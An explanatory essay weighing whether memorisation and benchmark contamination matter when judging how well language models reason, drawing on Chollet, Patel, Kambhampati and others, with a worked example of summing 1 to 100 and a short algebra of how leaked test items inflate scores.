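# Does memorisation matter when judging how well language models reason, if they keep improving and stay safe?

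## What memorisation, contamination and reasoning mean here

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large collection of documents. In post-training, the model imitates worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then earns rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning). *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes two sources for the reward, a second model trained on people's rankings of answers and software that checks whether an answer is right, which is useful in mathematics and programming. Models trained this way write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and they can build on earlier steps as they write the next one.

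To measure how good a model is, researchers usually give it a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, and report the share it gets right. Many benchmarks are on the internet, which is also where much of the training text comes from, so a model may have seen the test problems, or similar ones, in training. This is called contamination. When it happens, a high score could mean either that the model can solve problems of this kind or that it has already seen these particular ones.

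People disagree about how much the difference between memorisation and reasoning matters. If language models keep improving and stay safe, does it matter when assessing them whether their success comes from memory?

The argument that memorisation doesn't matter depends on the first condition, that models keep improving. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the AI researcher François Chollet, roughly, why models should have to succeed outside what they have seen if they see nearly everything and every task people care about falls within it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to their own work in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* and call it valid. They reply only that people who make this objection should say openly that they have given up the strict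 separation of training and test data, and that even perfect interpolation between known cases may not be equivalent in practice to handling unfamiliar ones.

The question's second condition is that models stay safe. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) warns that evaluations which fail to separate memorisation from generalisation can overstate what systems can safely do. If that is right, we cannot assume models are safe and then treat memorisation as a separate question.

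### One sum, five ways to get it right

A pupil asked to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 can reach the answer, 5,050, in at least five ways, ranging from remembering it to reasoning it out.

1. The pupil has seen this exact question with its answer, and writes down 5,050. If the teacher changes the last number to 90, nothing in memory helps.
2. The pupil has seen a reworded version: what do 100, 99, 98 and so on down to 1 come to? The words differ and the task is the same. Spiesberger and colleagues use almost this very pair, a sum counting up and a sum counting down, to illustrate what they treat as a duplicate.
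3. The pupil knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 and puts in 100. Asked for the sum from 1 to 250, the same pupil gets 31,375 without ever having met that question. But the formula covers only runs that start at 1 and go up by 1.
4. The pupil knows a general procedure: for any evenly spaced series, take the average of the first and last terms and multiply by the number of terms. Here that is 50½ × 100. It also disposes of 81,297 + 81,495 + … + 100,899, a hundred terms spaced 198 apart, which come to 91,098 × 100, or 9,109,800.
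5. The pupil has no formula and no rule for series, only ordinary arithmetic, and notices that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and 3 + 98 all make 101. There are 50 such pairs, so the answer must be 50 × 101. The pupil had no such method before the question came up.

Generations of teachers have credited the pairing trick to the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy in the 1780s. *Gauss's Day of Reckoning*, a 2006 essay by Brian Hayes in American Scientist, traces the story through more than a hundred tellings in eight languages. Most of the details turn out to be later embellishments. The 1856 memorial volume on which the other versions seem to depend has Gauss summing an arithmetic series, but it doesn't give the numbers 1 to 100 or hint at the trick. The earliest telling Hayes found with both is a 1938 biography. Essentially the same problem and solution appear in an eighth-century manuscript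 attributed to Alcuin of York.

So whether a method is new depends on who is using it. Gauss, if he did it, worked out for himself a trick that was already a thousand years old. But writers have retold the trick so often since then that it is almost certainly in a language model's training text. A model that sets out the pairs and arrives at 50 × 101 may be reproducing an account of somebody else's insight, and its written working would look the same if it had found the method itself.

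A correct answer also fails to show whether someone remembered it or worked it out. Marshall Chao, who went to school in China in the 1930s, wrote to American Scientist about practising on the abacus by repeatedly adding 1 through 100 until the total came to 5,050 every time. After enough practice, Chao must have known the answer by heart and also been able to work it out, and a teacher who looked only at the result could not have told which Chao had done.

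The five ways also overlap. Hayes invites readers to add the numbers from 1 to 100 the long way and finds that it is hard to keep this up. The numbers from 1 to 10 add up to 55, those from 11 to 20 to 155, and those from 21 to 30 to 255. Most people will notice the pattern well before the end, and so add a small invention of their own to a stored procedure.

### Where observers draw the line

Memorisation means answering a problem correctly in a way that depends on having seen that problem, or its answer, in training. Generalisation means answering correctly on problems that were not in the training data. By these definitions, the pupils who recall 5,050 when asked the original question or a reworded one have memorised. The pupil who uses the formula to sum 1 to 250 has generalised, though not very far.

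Many researchers draw the boundary elsewhere. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) notes that several definitions of memorisation compete, a prominent one being the reproduction of training text word for word, and cites work suggesting that memorisation may be a prerequisite for generalising well. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define memorisation as near-exact retrieval that typically survives only small changes of wording. They use "comprehension" for success that survives rewording and rests on learned associations. They reserve "reasoning" for a search through a chain of intermediate states, in which both the next step and the moment to stop depend on what the solver has found so far. Putting 100 into a formula involves hardly any search, so by their definitions the pupil who does this presumably comprehends, and the pupil who hits on the pairs reasons.

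Under these definitions, whether a question requires reasoning also depends on what the solver has seen before. A model that has seen three school mathematics questions of one style may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 can answer the next one almost automatically. So nobody can establish that a test question requires reasoning just by reading it.

Chollet gave Patel two definitions of reasoning while they were discussing a benchmark question about the ages of 30 students in a class. In the first, the solver finds a memorised template that fits the puzzle, puts in the new values and runs it. In the second, the solver has no stored program for the puzzle and builds one on the spot from pieces of existing programs. The formula and the averaging rule are both templates in this sense. Patel later objected that people would say a child who can solve any algebra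 problem has *learned* algebra, not memorised it. Chollet answered that people sometimes do exactly what the models do, and that somebody who learns to add has memorised a program.

That exchange is partly about the meaning of a word and partly a result of these people having different aims. Chollet wants to measure how well a system acquires skills it does not have, so he counts any skill it already has as memory, however general. Patel wants to know what work a machine could take over, and for that purpose a memorised addition program is as good as a derived one. Nwadike and colleagues want to find out why a model got a particular answer right or wrong, so they care about the process. Kempt and Lavie have the loosest standard for reasoning. They hold that a model is reasoning if it writes out intermediate steps, tests them and tries again, even if it learned the habit by imitation and does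 not understand the concepts. They add that such reasoning is brittle because it lacks grounding and common sense.

Subbarao Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" also describes the middle of the range, between looking an answer up and working it out. It means producing an answer by recombining material close to the training data.

Generalisation also comes in degrees. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it informally as the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before, and ranks it by how far it extends. Local generalisation covers new cases of a known kind, such as unseen photographs for a program that sorts cats from dogs. The pupil who moves from 1–100 to 1–250 is generalising locally. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers did not foresee. The standard example is making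 coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones.

Chollet holds that a procedure proven correct for every input faces no uncertainty and so displays no generalisation. A calculator with the formula built in would therefore not be on the scale at all. Chollet also distinguishes what is new to the system from what is new to both the system and its developers. If the programmers worked out the pairing trick and typed it in, the insight came from them.

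Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on problems that differ in kind, and not only in detail, from those in the training data. Whether a problem differs in kind is partly a matter of judgement. The series that starts at 81,297 is a new kind of problem for a pupil who has only practised runs from 1, but a routine one for a pupil who has practised all kinds of evenly spaced series.

### What counts as contamination

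Contamination means that the training data contains test problems or equivalents of them. An exact duplicate is a training item that contains a test problem word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is worded differently, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. Spiesberger and colleagues use both terms, and sort the duplicates they found for two sets of programming problems into seven forms, in order of distance from the original: near-verbatim restatement, paraphrase, the same task in another programming language, the same task in another human language, the complementary problem, a more general problem that contains the test problem as a special case, and a different problem that the same algorithm solves.

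The most distant form was the most common in both sets, but it only loosely fits the word "duplicate". For example, a training text might ask how many balls make a triangle with 100 in the bottom row, 99 in the next, and so on up to 1. The question doesn't mention the sum from 1 to 100, but it has the same method and answer. Researchers will disagree about whether a model that carries the method across has generalised or trained on the test, so any count of contaminated problems depends on how distant a match they still count as a duplicate.

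*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as any leakage of information that provides a signal for the correct label of at least one test example. Formally, some part of the training data is f(D), where D is the test set and f is one operation or several in a row. These operations can keep only some of the examples, scatter them among unrelated documents, drop the questions but keep the answers, reword the questions or answers, or surround them with extra material. The definition excludes practice at the task on other examples and exposure to the test questions without their answers, although both improve scores.

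Researchers disagree about whether practice on a task counts as contamination. Nwadike and colleagues, following earlier work, use the term "task contamination" when a benchmark's official training examples appear in a model's pretraining data, because the task is then no longer new to the model. Palavalli and colleagues say that training on those examples is clearly not contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) take a middle position in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They say that using knowledge of the test task during training is not malpractice, but still confounds comparisons between models. This seems the most useful view. If one class practised arithmetic series last week while another studied geometry, the first class has not cheated in today's test on series, but its marks are a poor guide to whether it is better at mathematics than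 the second.

Practice of this narrow kind can produce what Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalisation, in which gains reach unseen problems from the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. Researchers usually keep some test problems out of training so that success on them shows generalisation rather than recall of the answers. However, success on these held-out problems does not show whether the gain extends beyond the benchmark.

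### Inflated scores, hidden processes and success elsewhere

People arguing about memorisation often merge three questions: whether a score is inflated, how the model reaches its answers, and whether it will succeed elsewhere. Answering one does not settle the others.

Inflation is the difference between a model's reported score and the score it would get on equally hard unseen problems. Contamination does not always cause it, just as a leaked answer sheet raises a pupil's mark only if the pupil could not have done the sum without it. An uninflated score also does not show which method was used, since a pupil who knows the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to n and a pupil who works out how to pair the numbers will do equally well on new sums of that kind.

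It is harder to establish how a model reaches its answers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models sometimes solve school mathematics problems correctly even when researchers remove all of the written reasoning. The model may have computed the answer internally, or it may have memorised it. To tell these apart, the researchers change the questions slightly. If a question asks for the sum from 1 to 90 instead of 1 to 100, a model that relies on recall may still answer 5,050 when the correct answer is now 4,095. It may also fail when only the wording changes, which should not affect a model that works out the answer. The method is sensible but coarse, because it detects only recall of a particular answer. A model that has memorised a formula passes both checks.

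A model's success on unfamiliar problems depends on which field they come from. Chollet and others run the ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of small coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own rule for the solver to discover. They keep the final test puzzles private, which is meant to rule out plain recall. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) nonetheless found that the reasoning performance of 2025 systems was still tied to how well the training data covered the domain, which they regard as a source of new forms of contamination. They also credit these systems with "non-zero fluid intelligence", or some real ability to adapt to unfamiliar problems. A good result on private puzzles can therefore be genuine without showing how the system would do in a field its training barely covered.

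How the model reaches its answers matters least of the three for its own sake. Someone who needs a column of figures added has no reason to care whether the machine remembered the formula or derived it. Chollet accepts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that performance on a task is the right measure of success if and only if handling the task as initially specified is all anyone wants from the system. People who think memorisation hardly matters believe this condition holds for most of what models do, or soon will. Chollet disagrees because he thinks the tasks keep changing.

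## The case that memorisation matters less as models improve

Patel pressed Chollet on this by asking when, in an ordinary day's work, a programmer at Google does something they could not do by fetching a stored template. Chollet answered that every day of every person's life is full of new things they have not been prepared for. Patel then asked when anyone would find out if a remote programmer were secretly a language model. Chollet offered to send the employee an ARC puzzle. When Patel asked for something that was part of the job, Chollet said that programmers have to deal with novelty all the time, and a little later that the boss would probably know on the first day.

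Later in the interview, Patel imagined someone recording every remote worker's screen, working out which skills the workers use, and training a model on the result. The model then takes all the jobs and produces trillions of dollars' worth of work. Patel asked whether that would still be memorisation. Chollet said yes, and that memorisation can automate almost anything as long as the work doesn't change. Asked whether most jobs are like that, Chollet said only that "potentially, there are lots of things that you can automate".

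This is a large concession, because it reduces the complaint that a model only memorises to a prediction about how fast jobs change, at least for anyone who mainly wants the work done.

Patel takes the possibility seriously because the models are trained on so much text. A task can be new to everybody in an office and still resemble thousands of things in a training corpus. Chollet had explained how this might defeat even the ARC benchmark. Someone could write puzzles by hand and have a program generate hundreds of millions of variations, enough of which would overlap with the hidden test. Patel asked in reply, if this works for everything that supposedly requires intelligence, "then what good is intelligence?" He described some of this questioning as devil's advocacy, and has since come to disagree with part of it.

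### Drill and new ideas

Patel thinks critics give people too much credit in the common argument that people, unlike the models, seem to learn from a few examples. Children don't derive mathematics from the axioms of set theory. They spend years on pre-algebra and then a year on algebra, repeating the same kinds of problem, and nobody discounts their ability because they learned it this way. Chollet agreed that school mostly teaches memorisation and that people can't reason without remembered material.

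Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), took the point further with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, using an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, and no individual could reason them all out. Young hunters copy their elders and perhaps adjust a detail. Sutton called this a small thing on top of learning by trial and error, which squirrels do without schooling. He may be right about intelligence in general, but this is a weak reply about usefulness, because people mostly want machines to do work that humans learn from other humans and that squirrels don't do.

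The comparison with drill shows that repetition can produce understanding in a child, but not that it has done so in a model, which also needs far more repetition. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, acknowledged to Patel in *Dario Amodei* (2026) that models train on trillions of words, more than a person ever sees. He called this a genuine puzzle and guessed that it probably doesn't matter.

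Patel asked why creativity can't "just be interpolation on a higher dimension", meaning that a new idea might be a point between old ones in a space with enough dimensions to hold them all. In biographies, scientists develop theories by comparing existing ideas and trying slightly different combinations of them. Chollet granted that interpolation can be creative, and that even somebody proving a theorem relies on the structure of proofs they have seen before.

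Patel also cited a phenomenon called grokking as evidence. A small neural network learning a kind of arithmetic first memorises its training examples and fails on all others, but if training goes on for long enough, it starts getting unseen sums right. Patel argued that something similar should happen across skills, because a model has limited room and one general program takes up less of it than many separate ones. Chollet agreed that models have to compress what they learn and that this leads to some generalisation, though not enough for every kind of novelty. If Patel is right, a model that keeps improving should rely less on stored answers and more on general methods, and worries about memorisation would fade without anyone having to address them.

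### Results without explanations

The arguments so far take it as given that models memorise, and concern what harm this does. Grunewald (2023), in *Against LLM Reductionism*, objects instead to the word "just" in claims that a language model is just a look-up table or just an autocomplete engine. Grunewald accepts that there is some truth in these claims, but argues that they suggest to readers that the model only recites, and so cannot cope with anything far from its training data, and that this is either false or not obviously true.

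Grunewald cites a 2022 study in which Lewkowycz and colleagues searched a model's training data for traces of the 100 mathematics problems it did best on and found none. Changing the wording or numbers didn't make the model do worse either. Grunewald also quotes the writer Gwern, who pointed out that if anyone builds an intelligent machine, people will be able to describe it as "just" some procedure, because that is what success would consist of. Grunewald concludes only that people should be slow to say what language models will never do, and equally slow to say what must be happening inside them.

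Grunewald's argument is independent of Patel's. If Grunewald is right, critics overestimate how much of the models' success comes from memory. Patel's argument would hold even if nearly all of it came from memory.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, says that the aim is to build models that solve problems that matter, and that it is "more productive to talk about what they can do" than to explain their successes away. Bubeck works for a company that sells the models, but people without that interest also see merit in this argument. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who often criticises claims about AI, compares the models to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold relies on statistical associations that nobody can spell out, but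 they seem to work. Kambhampati suspects that the models are doing approximate retrieval, but doesn't deny that they work, and said "We are in wondrous times" when asked about the OpenAI model that solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026.

Mitchell also explains why this isn't enough. People want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust the system, including in fields where nobody can easily check the answer. The strength of Bubeck's position therefore depends on how easily answers can be checked. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the proof is right, however the model produced it. If a model gives advice that nobody can check in time, the user has to rely on the model's record on similar questions, which contamination distorts. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people should want a system that applies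 an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. That seems a better standard than either "it works" or "it understands", and under it memorisation matters only to the extent that it makes a model's success inconsistent.

### Bringing every task into training

Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to their own work, which is that developers can make every common task familiar by training models on it, instead of aiming for success on unfamiliar kinds of problem. They also warn against reading their paper as a debunking. They write that their results show benchmark gains to be partly shallow but not illusory, and that a reader who missed the difference could become complacent about what AI is about to do.

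According to Patel, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in 2025 that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work if somebody collected enough data. Ideally, developers would first train a model on the contents of "every screen in America", then reward it for results that are far off but easy to judge, such as whether a website works, whether people like it and whether it makes money. The model would need the recordings because it can't learn from the reward if it never produces a working website. Douglas also attributes the slow progress of robots to a lack of data. Programmers have shared an enormous amount of code publicly on the website GitHub, but nobody has comparable recordings of people moving about their daily lives. On this view, when a model can't do a task, developers can fix the problem by collecting the relevant data.

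By the end of that year, Patel was arguing against this plan in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Companies were paying for training that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, whereas people don't need to practise on every piece of software they might use. Patel describes a dinner where a biologist talked about looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has other small tasks to do after this one, so building a training programme for every task would cost more than it saved. Patel now thinks it is impossible to automate even a single job by building in a fixed set of skills.

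Chollet had been saying something similar in 2024. A defender can still reply, as Dwarkesh Podcast explains, that a developer can teach a skill once in training and copy it to every user, which is far more efficient than having each copy of the model learn it again on the job. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

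When Patel put the sceptical questions to Amodei two months later, Amodei rejected the idea that a model has to practise everything. The early language model GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of literary text, fan fiction as Amodei remembered it, and getting better at that didn't help much with other kinds of writing. Its successor GPT-2 trained on a broad sweep of the internet and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, doing a rough linear regression although it had never seen that exact thing before. Amodei says that training by reward is now broadening in the same way, from mathematics competitions to code and many other tasks, and that developers want this variety to make the model generalise, not to cover every skill.

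Amodei argues that a model can pick up the details of a particular workplace from its context, the text in front of it while it works. A person would need days or weeks to read a context of a million tokens (roughly, words), and a programming model can take in a company's code that way instead of spending six months learning it. Patel had used similar evidence against Chollet, pointing out that Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate into a language with fewer than 200 living speakers when given a grammar book and a dictionary for it. Chollet thought the model had found a suitable template in its training data. Patel objected to Amodei that a codebase is an unusually complete written record and that most jobs have nothing like it. Amodei concluded that broad training and learning from context "may just be enough" for what Anthropic expects of AI, though he said there could be gaps.

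So people have two different reasons for thinking memorisation is unimportant. Douglas expects training to cover the work, while Amodei expects it to produce models that can handle work it did not cover. Some algebra helps show how each would affect a test score.

### What a leak does to a score

Suppose that a share *c* of a benchmark's problems has leaked into the training data, and that the model gets all of those right. On problems it has not seen, its accuracy is *g*. Its score is then

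*c* + (1 − *c*)*g*.

With no leak, it would have scored *g*. The inflation is the difference:

*c* + (1 − *c*)*g* − *g* = *c*(1 − *g*).

A better model gets fewer problems wrong without a leak, so leaked problems inflate its score less. The example below assumes that 40% of the problems have leaked (*c* = 0.4).

| Accuracy on unseen problems | Reported score | Inflation in points | Failures per 100 without the leak | Failures per 100 with the leak |
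|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 36 | 90 | 54 |
| 50% | 70% | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 90% | 94% | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

As the model's real accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, inflation falls from 20 points to 4. This is the arithmetic behind the idea that memorisation matters less as models improve, and it is correct on these assumptions. The defender can add that a leak that stays the same size makes progress look slower than it is, since the score rises by only 24 points while real accuracy rises by 40.

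The last two columns, however, show that in every row the leak hides 40% of the failures, so the real failure rate is 1/(1 − *c*) times the visible one, or two thirds higher. Whether that matters depends on what the score is for. Somebody who uses the model for single questions, and loses a little each time it is wrong, can reasonably ignore the difference between 6 failures in a hundred and 10. The difference matters more if a job has ten independent steps that all have to succeed. The model should finish 54% of such jobs at 94% a step and 35% at 90%, so a gap of 4 points per step becomes a gap of 19 points in finished jobs.

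Researchers also replace easy benchmarks with harder ones. AI benchmarks now "get created and solved with clockwork regularity", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI gave up a software engineering benchmark it had published only in August 2024, citing flawed tests and contamination, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. On a harder test *g* is low again, and if the same 40% had leaked, a model that could solve one unseen problem in ten would score 46%. People use the newest and hardest tests to find out what the best models can do, so the inflation would be worst where they most want an accurate score.

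The value of *c* can also change. Spiesberger and colleagues expect larger training corpora to contain more test problems unless developers filter the data more thoroughly. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while *c* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, inflation rises from 10 points to 12, even though the model is much better.

The defender can reply that a new benchmark starts with a low *g*, but also with a low *c* if its problems are really new. Inflation would then be small at first, grow as the problems spread across the internet, and shrink again as the models master them. This is a good reply if nobody had published close equivalents of the problems before the benchmark came out, which is hard to guarantee for problems that resemble textbook exercises.

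Leaked problems may also be mostly easy ones. Spiesberger and colleagues found that in one set of programming problems, the easier ones were more likely to have a duplicate in the training data. If the model would have solved 80% of the leaked problems anyway, a leak of 40% of the benchmark adds only 8 points to its score, whatever its accuracy on the rest. However, the formula leaves out shallow generalisation, which may mean that *g*, measured on a benchmark's own held-out items, already overstates how well the model would do on anything else.

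The reply that best captures Patel's original argument is that everyday tasks have leaked into training data too. Let *d* be the share of a user's tasks that the model has in effect already seen, and assume again that it gets those right. Its success rate in use is *d* + (1 − *d*)*g*, and the benchmark overstates this by (*c* − *d*)(1 − *g*). The model with 50% accuracy on unseen problems and a reported score of 70% will succeed 80% of the time for a user with *d* = 0.6, so the contaminated benchmark understates its success rate for that user. For a user with *d* = 0.1, it will succeed 55% of the time.

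Douglas plans to push *d* towards 1, where *g* drops out and the model's ability to handle anything new makes no difference. Amodei is counting on a higher *g*, which makes *d* matter less. At 90% accuracy on unseen problems, the same two users would get 96% and 91%. Either approach would work for the defender, but a high *g* is safer to depend on, because *d* can fall without any change in the model, for instance when a firm replaces its software or a government rewrites its tax rules.

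## The case that memorised success hides limits

Chollet's case against relying on memory mostly concerns how often things like tax rules change, but it begins with a distinction between skill and intelligence. Skill is how well a system does a task, and intelligence, as Chollet uses the word, is how efficiently it learns a task it couldn't do before. Suppose two people speak equally good Portuguese, one after six months with a grammar book and the other after twenty years in Lisbon. They would get similar marks in a Portuguese exam, but most people would bet on the first to learn Hungarian faster. ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the ARC tests, likewise argues that developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill for a machine, which hides how well it learns.

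One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that Chollet's definition, efficiency at acquiring skills, covers the whole "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence", but agrees that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. That is enough for Chollet's argument, which requires only that a system could be very good at many things and still be slow to learn the next one.

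Chollet then argues that the space of possible tasks is infinite, so a model trained on millions of them has still seen "zero percent of the total space", as he told Patel. He concludes that learning skills one at a time will never produce general intelligence. This alone shouldn't worry a user much, because one short program can do infinitely many sums, and nobody will ever want most of the possible tasks done.

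The argument that the world changes is stronger. Chollet says many insects get through life on behaviour fixed in their genes. If the human environment had been as predictable, he argues, evolution would have given people a fixed program too, and they would not have needed to learn. He also compares life to a strategy game in which part of the map is hidden and the explored parts may have changed since the player last looked. The player could memorise every route if the map were complete and never changed, but in this game has to work routes out along the way.

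The comparison with evolution is weak in one respect, because evolution needs many generations to rewrite a genome, while an AI company can retrain a model in months. If tax law changes once a year and new models come out twice a year, a model that relies on memory stays roughly up to date. Chollet's argument therefore depends on changes that happen faster than retraining, or that are too local for anyone to collect data on. In 2024 he said that a self-driving car would fail if moved from the San Francisco Bay Area to New York or London without training there, though Douglas would presumably reply that the company should train it in the new city.

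Memory is enough when the task doesn't change. Chollet conceded to Patel that this might cover a lot of jobs, and that people constantly mix recall with reasoning. He later went further, saying that people already know what to do in most situations because they have been in them before, and need intelligence only for the unexpected. This seems to conflict with his remark that an ordinary day contains more novelty than any language model could handle. Both could be true if the unexpected part is small but turns up in nearly every job. A bookkeeper who processes 95 of every 100 invoices out of habit still has to deal with the other five, and a machine that can't do that will still need a bookkeeper to handle them.

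*On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, which mostly sides with Chollet, traces his disagreement with Dwarkesh Patel to a belief about how predictable the world is. Patel thought Chollet was defining models as incapable of generalising. The commentator thinks Chollet's deeper claim was that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to get by on memory, and that without this belief Chollet would be much more hopeful about simply making models larger.

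### How Chollet's position has moved

In an August 2024 talk, summarised in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet attributed the models' apparent progress in their weak areas to superficial, brittle fixes. But he had told Patel that he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the spot to something truly new relative to its training data.

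Some of that arrived within months. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating for OpenAI's o3 model. In January 2025, he wrote that a system which passes the first ARC test has something that "isn't pure memorized skill". The software developer Simon Willison quoted both remarks on his weblog.

He didn't conclude that the problem had gone away. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and colleagues gave two conditions under which current systems can reliably automate a kind of task with no new science. The training text must cover the field well enough, and there must be a way to check whether an attempt worked. Competition mathematics and programming meet both. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) adds that models still depend on training for particular tasks, but that this training now includes chains of reasoning as well as the literal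 task data. If so, a model can memorise how to approach a kind of problem, which is much more useful than memorising answers.

Both reports contrast this with human reasoning, which they describe as not bound by knowledge in the same way. That is hard to accept as it stands, because a good chemist can't reason about contract law without first learning some. It is more defensible to say that people pick up the missing knowledge quickly, from a few examples, while doing the job.

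Chollet still called models "reliant on memorization and retrieval" in *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, a Fast Company Middle East interview from the launch of the third ARC test in 2026. He said they know more than any person but are very poor at recombining that knowledge to make sense of something new.

His expectations about work have changed more. In 2024 he said that people were using language models as a source of code snippets, and that in five years there would be more software engineers, not fewer. By April 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that AI agents would transform software engineering "and eventually most of the economy". Both forecasts can come true, but the second allows for a much larger effect from AI. In the January report, machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "firmly within the realm of science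 fiction". In the April report, they were "still well outside our reach".

ARC Prize says that automating most valuable work is a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, which is consistent with what Chollet has said since 2019. But on the question of what work machines will take over, he and Patel have nearly swapped positions. By the end of 2025, Patel doubted that a fixed set of skills could automate even one job.

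### Retrieval, reliability and reasons

Kambhampati hypothesises that models are doing approximate retrieval when they appear to reason. He told Quanta Magazine that a reasoning model is a language model with more specific training and "no extra magic". Given how developers train these models, he finds it implausible that one would write a true account of its reasoning before giving the solution, because writing such an account is much harder than guessing the solution. He compares the written steps to words that people mumble to jog their memory. The steps add text to the context that makes a good continuation more likely, even if they don't make sense. This fits his laboratory's finding that irrelevant steps did not harm one model's performance.

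The hypothesis also explains why models improve fastest at mathematics and programming, where developers can reward every success automatically. The model then only has to learn enough examples of what the steps look like to combine them into a plausible result, which a person or a program can check.

It is less clear what the hypothesis rules out. If "approximate" covers both a lightly edited copy and a long new proof built from known techniques, almost any success will count as retrieval. The most testable part is what Kambhampati calls the inference horizon, a limit on how many steps training has prepared a model to follow. He thinks researchers at Apple ran into this limit in 2025, when models' accuracy collapsed on surprisingly simple puzzles. Bubeck says those results came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. Kambhampati's account allows for a longer horizon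 in newer models, but a model that had really learned the procedure shouldn't have such a short one.

Linzen asks for an algorithm that works reliably, which tests for the same thing without requiring a theory of what is inside the model. Someone who can add two-digit numbers on paper can also add twenty-digit ones, though slowly and with occasional mistakes. Chollet told Patel that language models failed to generalise in this way on the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said the models of 2024 could handle shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but not nine, although nine is no harder. Patel thought people were much the same.

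Mitchell also asks that models get the right answer for the right reason. A pupil, for example, might notice that problems containing the word "altogether" usually require addition. The pupil gets through a whole chapter this way, then wrongly adds the numbers in a problem about a child who had 12 sweets altogether and gave away 5. The teacher could not have predicted this mistake from the pupil's earlier marks. A shortcut works only while the clue happens to match the answer, so someone who knows that a model is using one can at least guess where it will fail.

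### From scores to abilities

The researcher James Fodor argued in 2025 that people infer too much from benchmark results. A high score is informative only if there is reason to think the benchmark predicts how well the model will do on related tasks outside it, and few benchmarks come with evidence of this. Most lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists have worried about the same problem in IQ tests for decades. Practising for an IQ test raises people's scores but makes those scores worse at predicting how well they will do at other things.

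We can usually infer people's ability from their success in a hard exam, because they have few other ways to pass. Fodor points out that machines often do have other ways, as chess programs showed. He cites results from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where human experts did four times as well as non-experts on the hardest questions and only twice as well on the easier ones, while language models scored about the same on both. Apparently, different things made the questions hard for people and for models. He also cites interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks when deciding whether to adopt or develop models. Most of them struggled to relate the benchmark questions to anything their customers needed.

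Fodor also claims that language models don't learn the underlying structure of problems. His evidence comes largely from models such as BERT and GPT-4. He doubted that the reasoning models then appearing would be much different, but noted that they were too new to have been evaluated properly. This claim has held up poorly, as even Chollet now accepts that reasoning models can adapt to some unfamiliar problems. But the point about construct validity doesn't depend on which models are current, and it applies to a score of 95% as much as to one of 40%.

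### How anyone knows that models improve

The claim that memorisation stops mattering as models improve depends on their actually improving, and much of the evidence for that comes from benchmarks. Patel brought up people who expect intelligence to come from scale. They rely on scaling laws, which relate the computing power used to train a model to its performance. Chollet replied that this performance is measured on benchmarks, which a system can solve by memorising a finite set of reasoning patterns. If he is right, the argument is circular, because its evidence that memorisation doesn't matter is a rise in scores that memorisation may have caused.

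Suppose a benchmark score rises from 46% to 70% between one generation of a model and the next. Under the formula *c* + (1 − *c*)*g*, where *c* is the share of problems that leaked and *g* is accuracy on unseen problems, either of two changes could explain this. The leaked share may have stayed at 10% while accuracy on unseen problems rose from 40% to 67%, or that accuracy may have stayed at 40% while the leaked share grew from 10% to 50%. Nobody could tell from the two scores alone whether the model had become much better at unseen problems or had only memorised more of the test.

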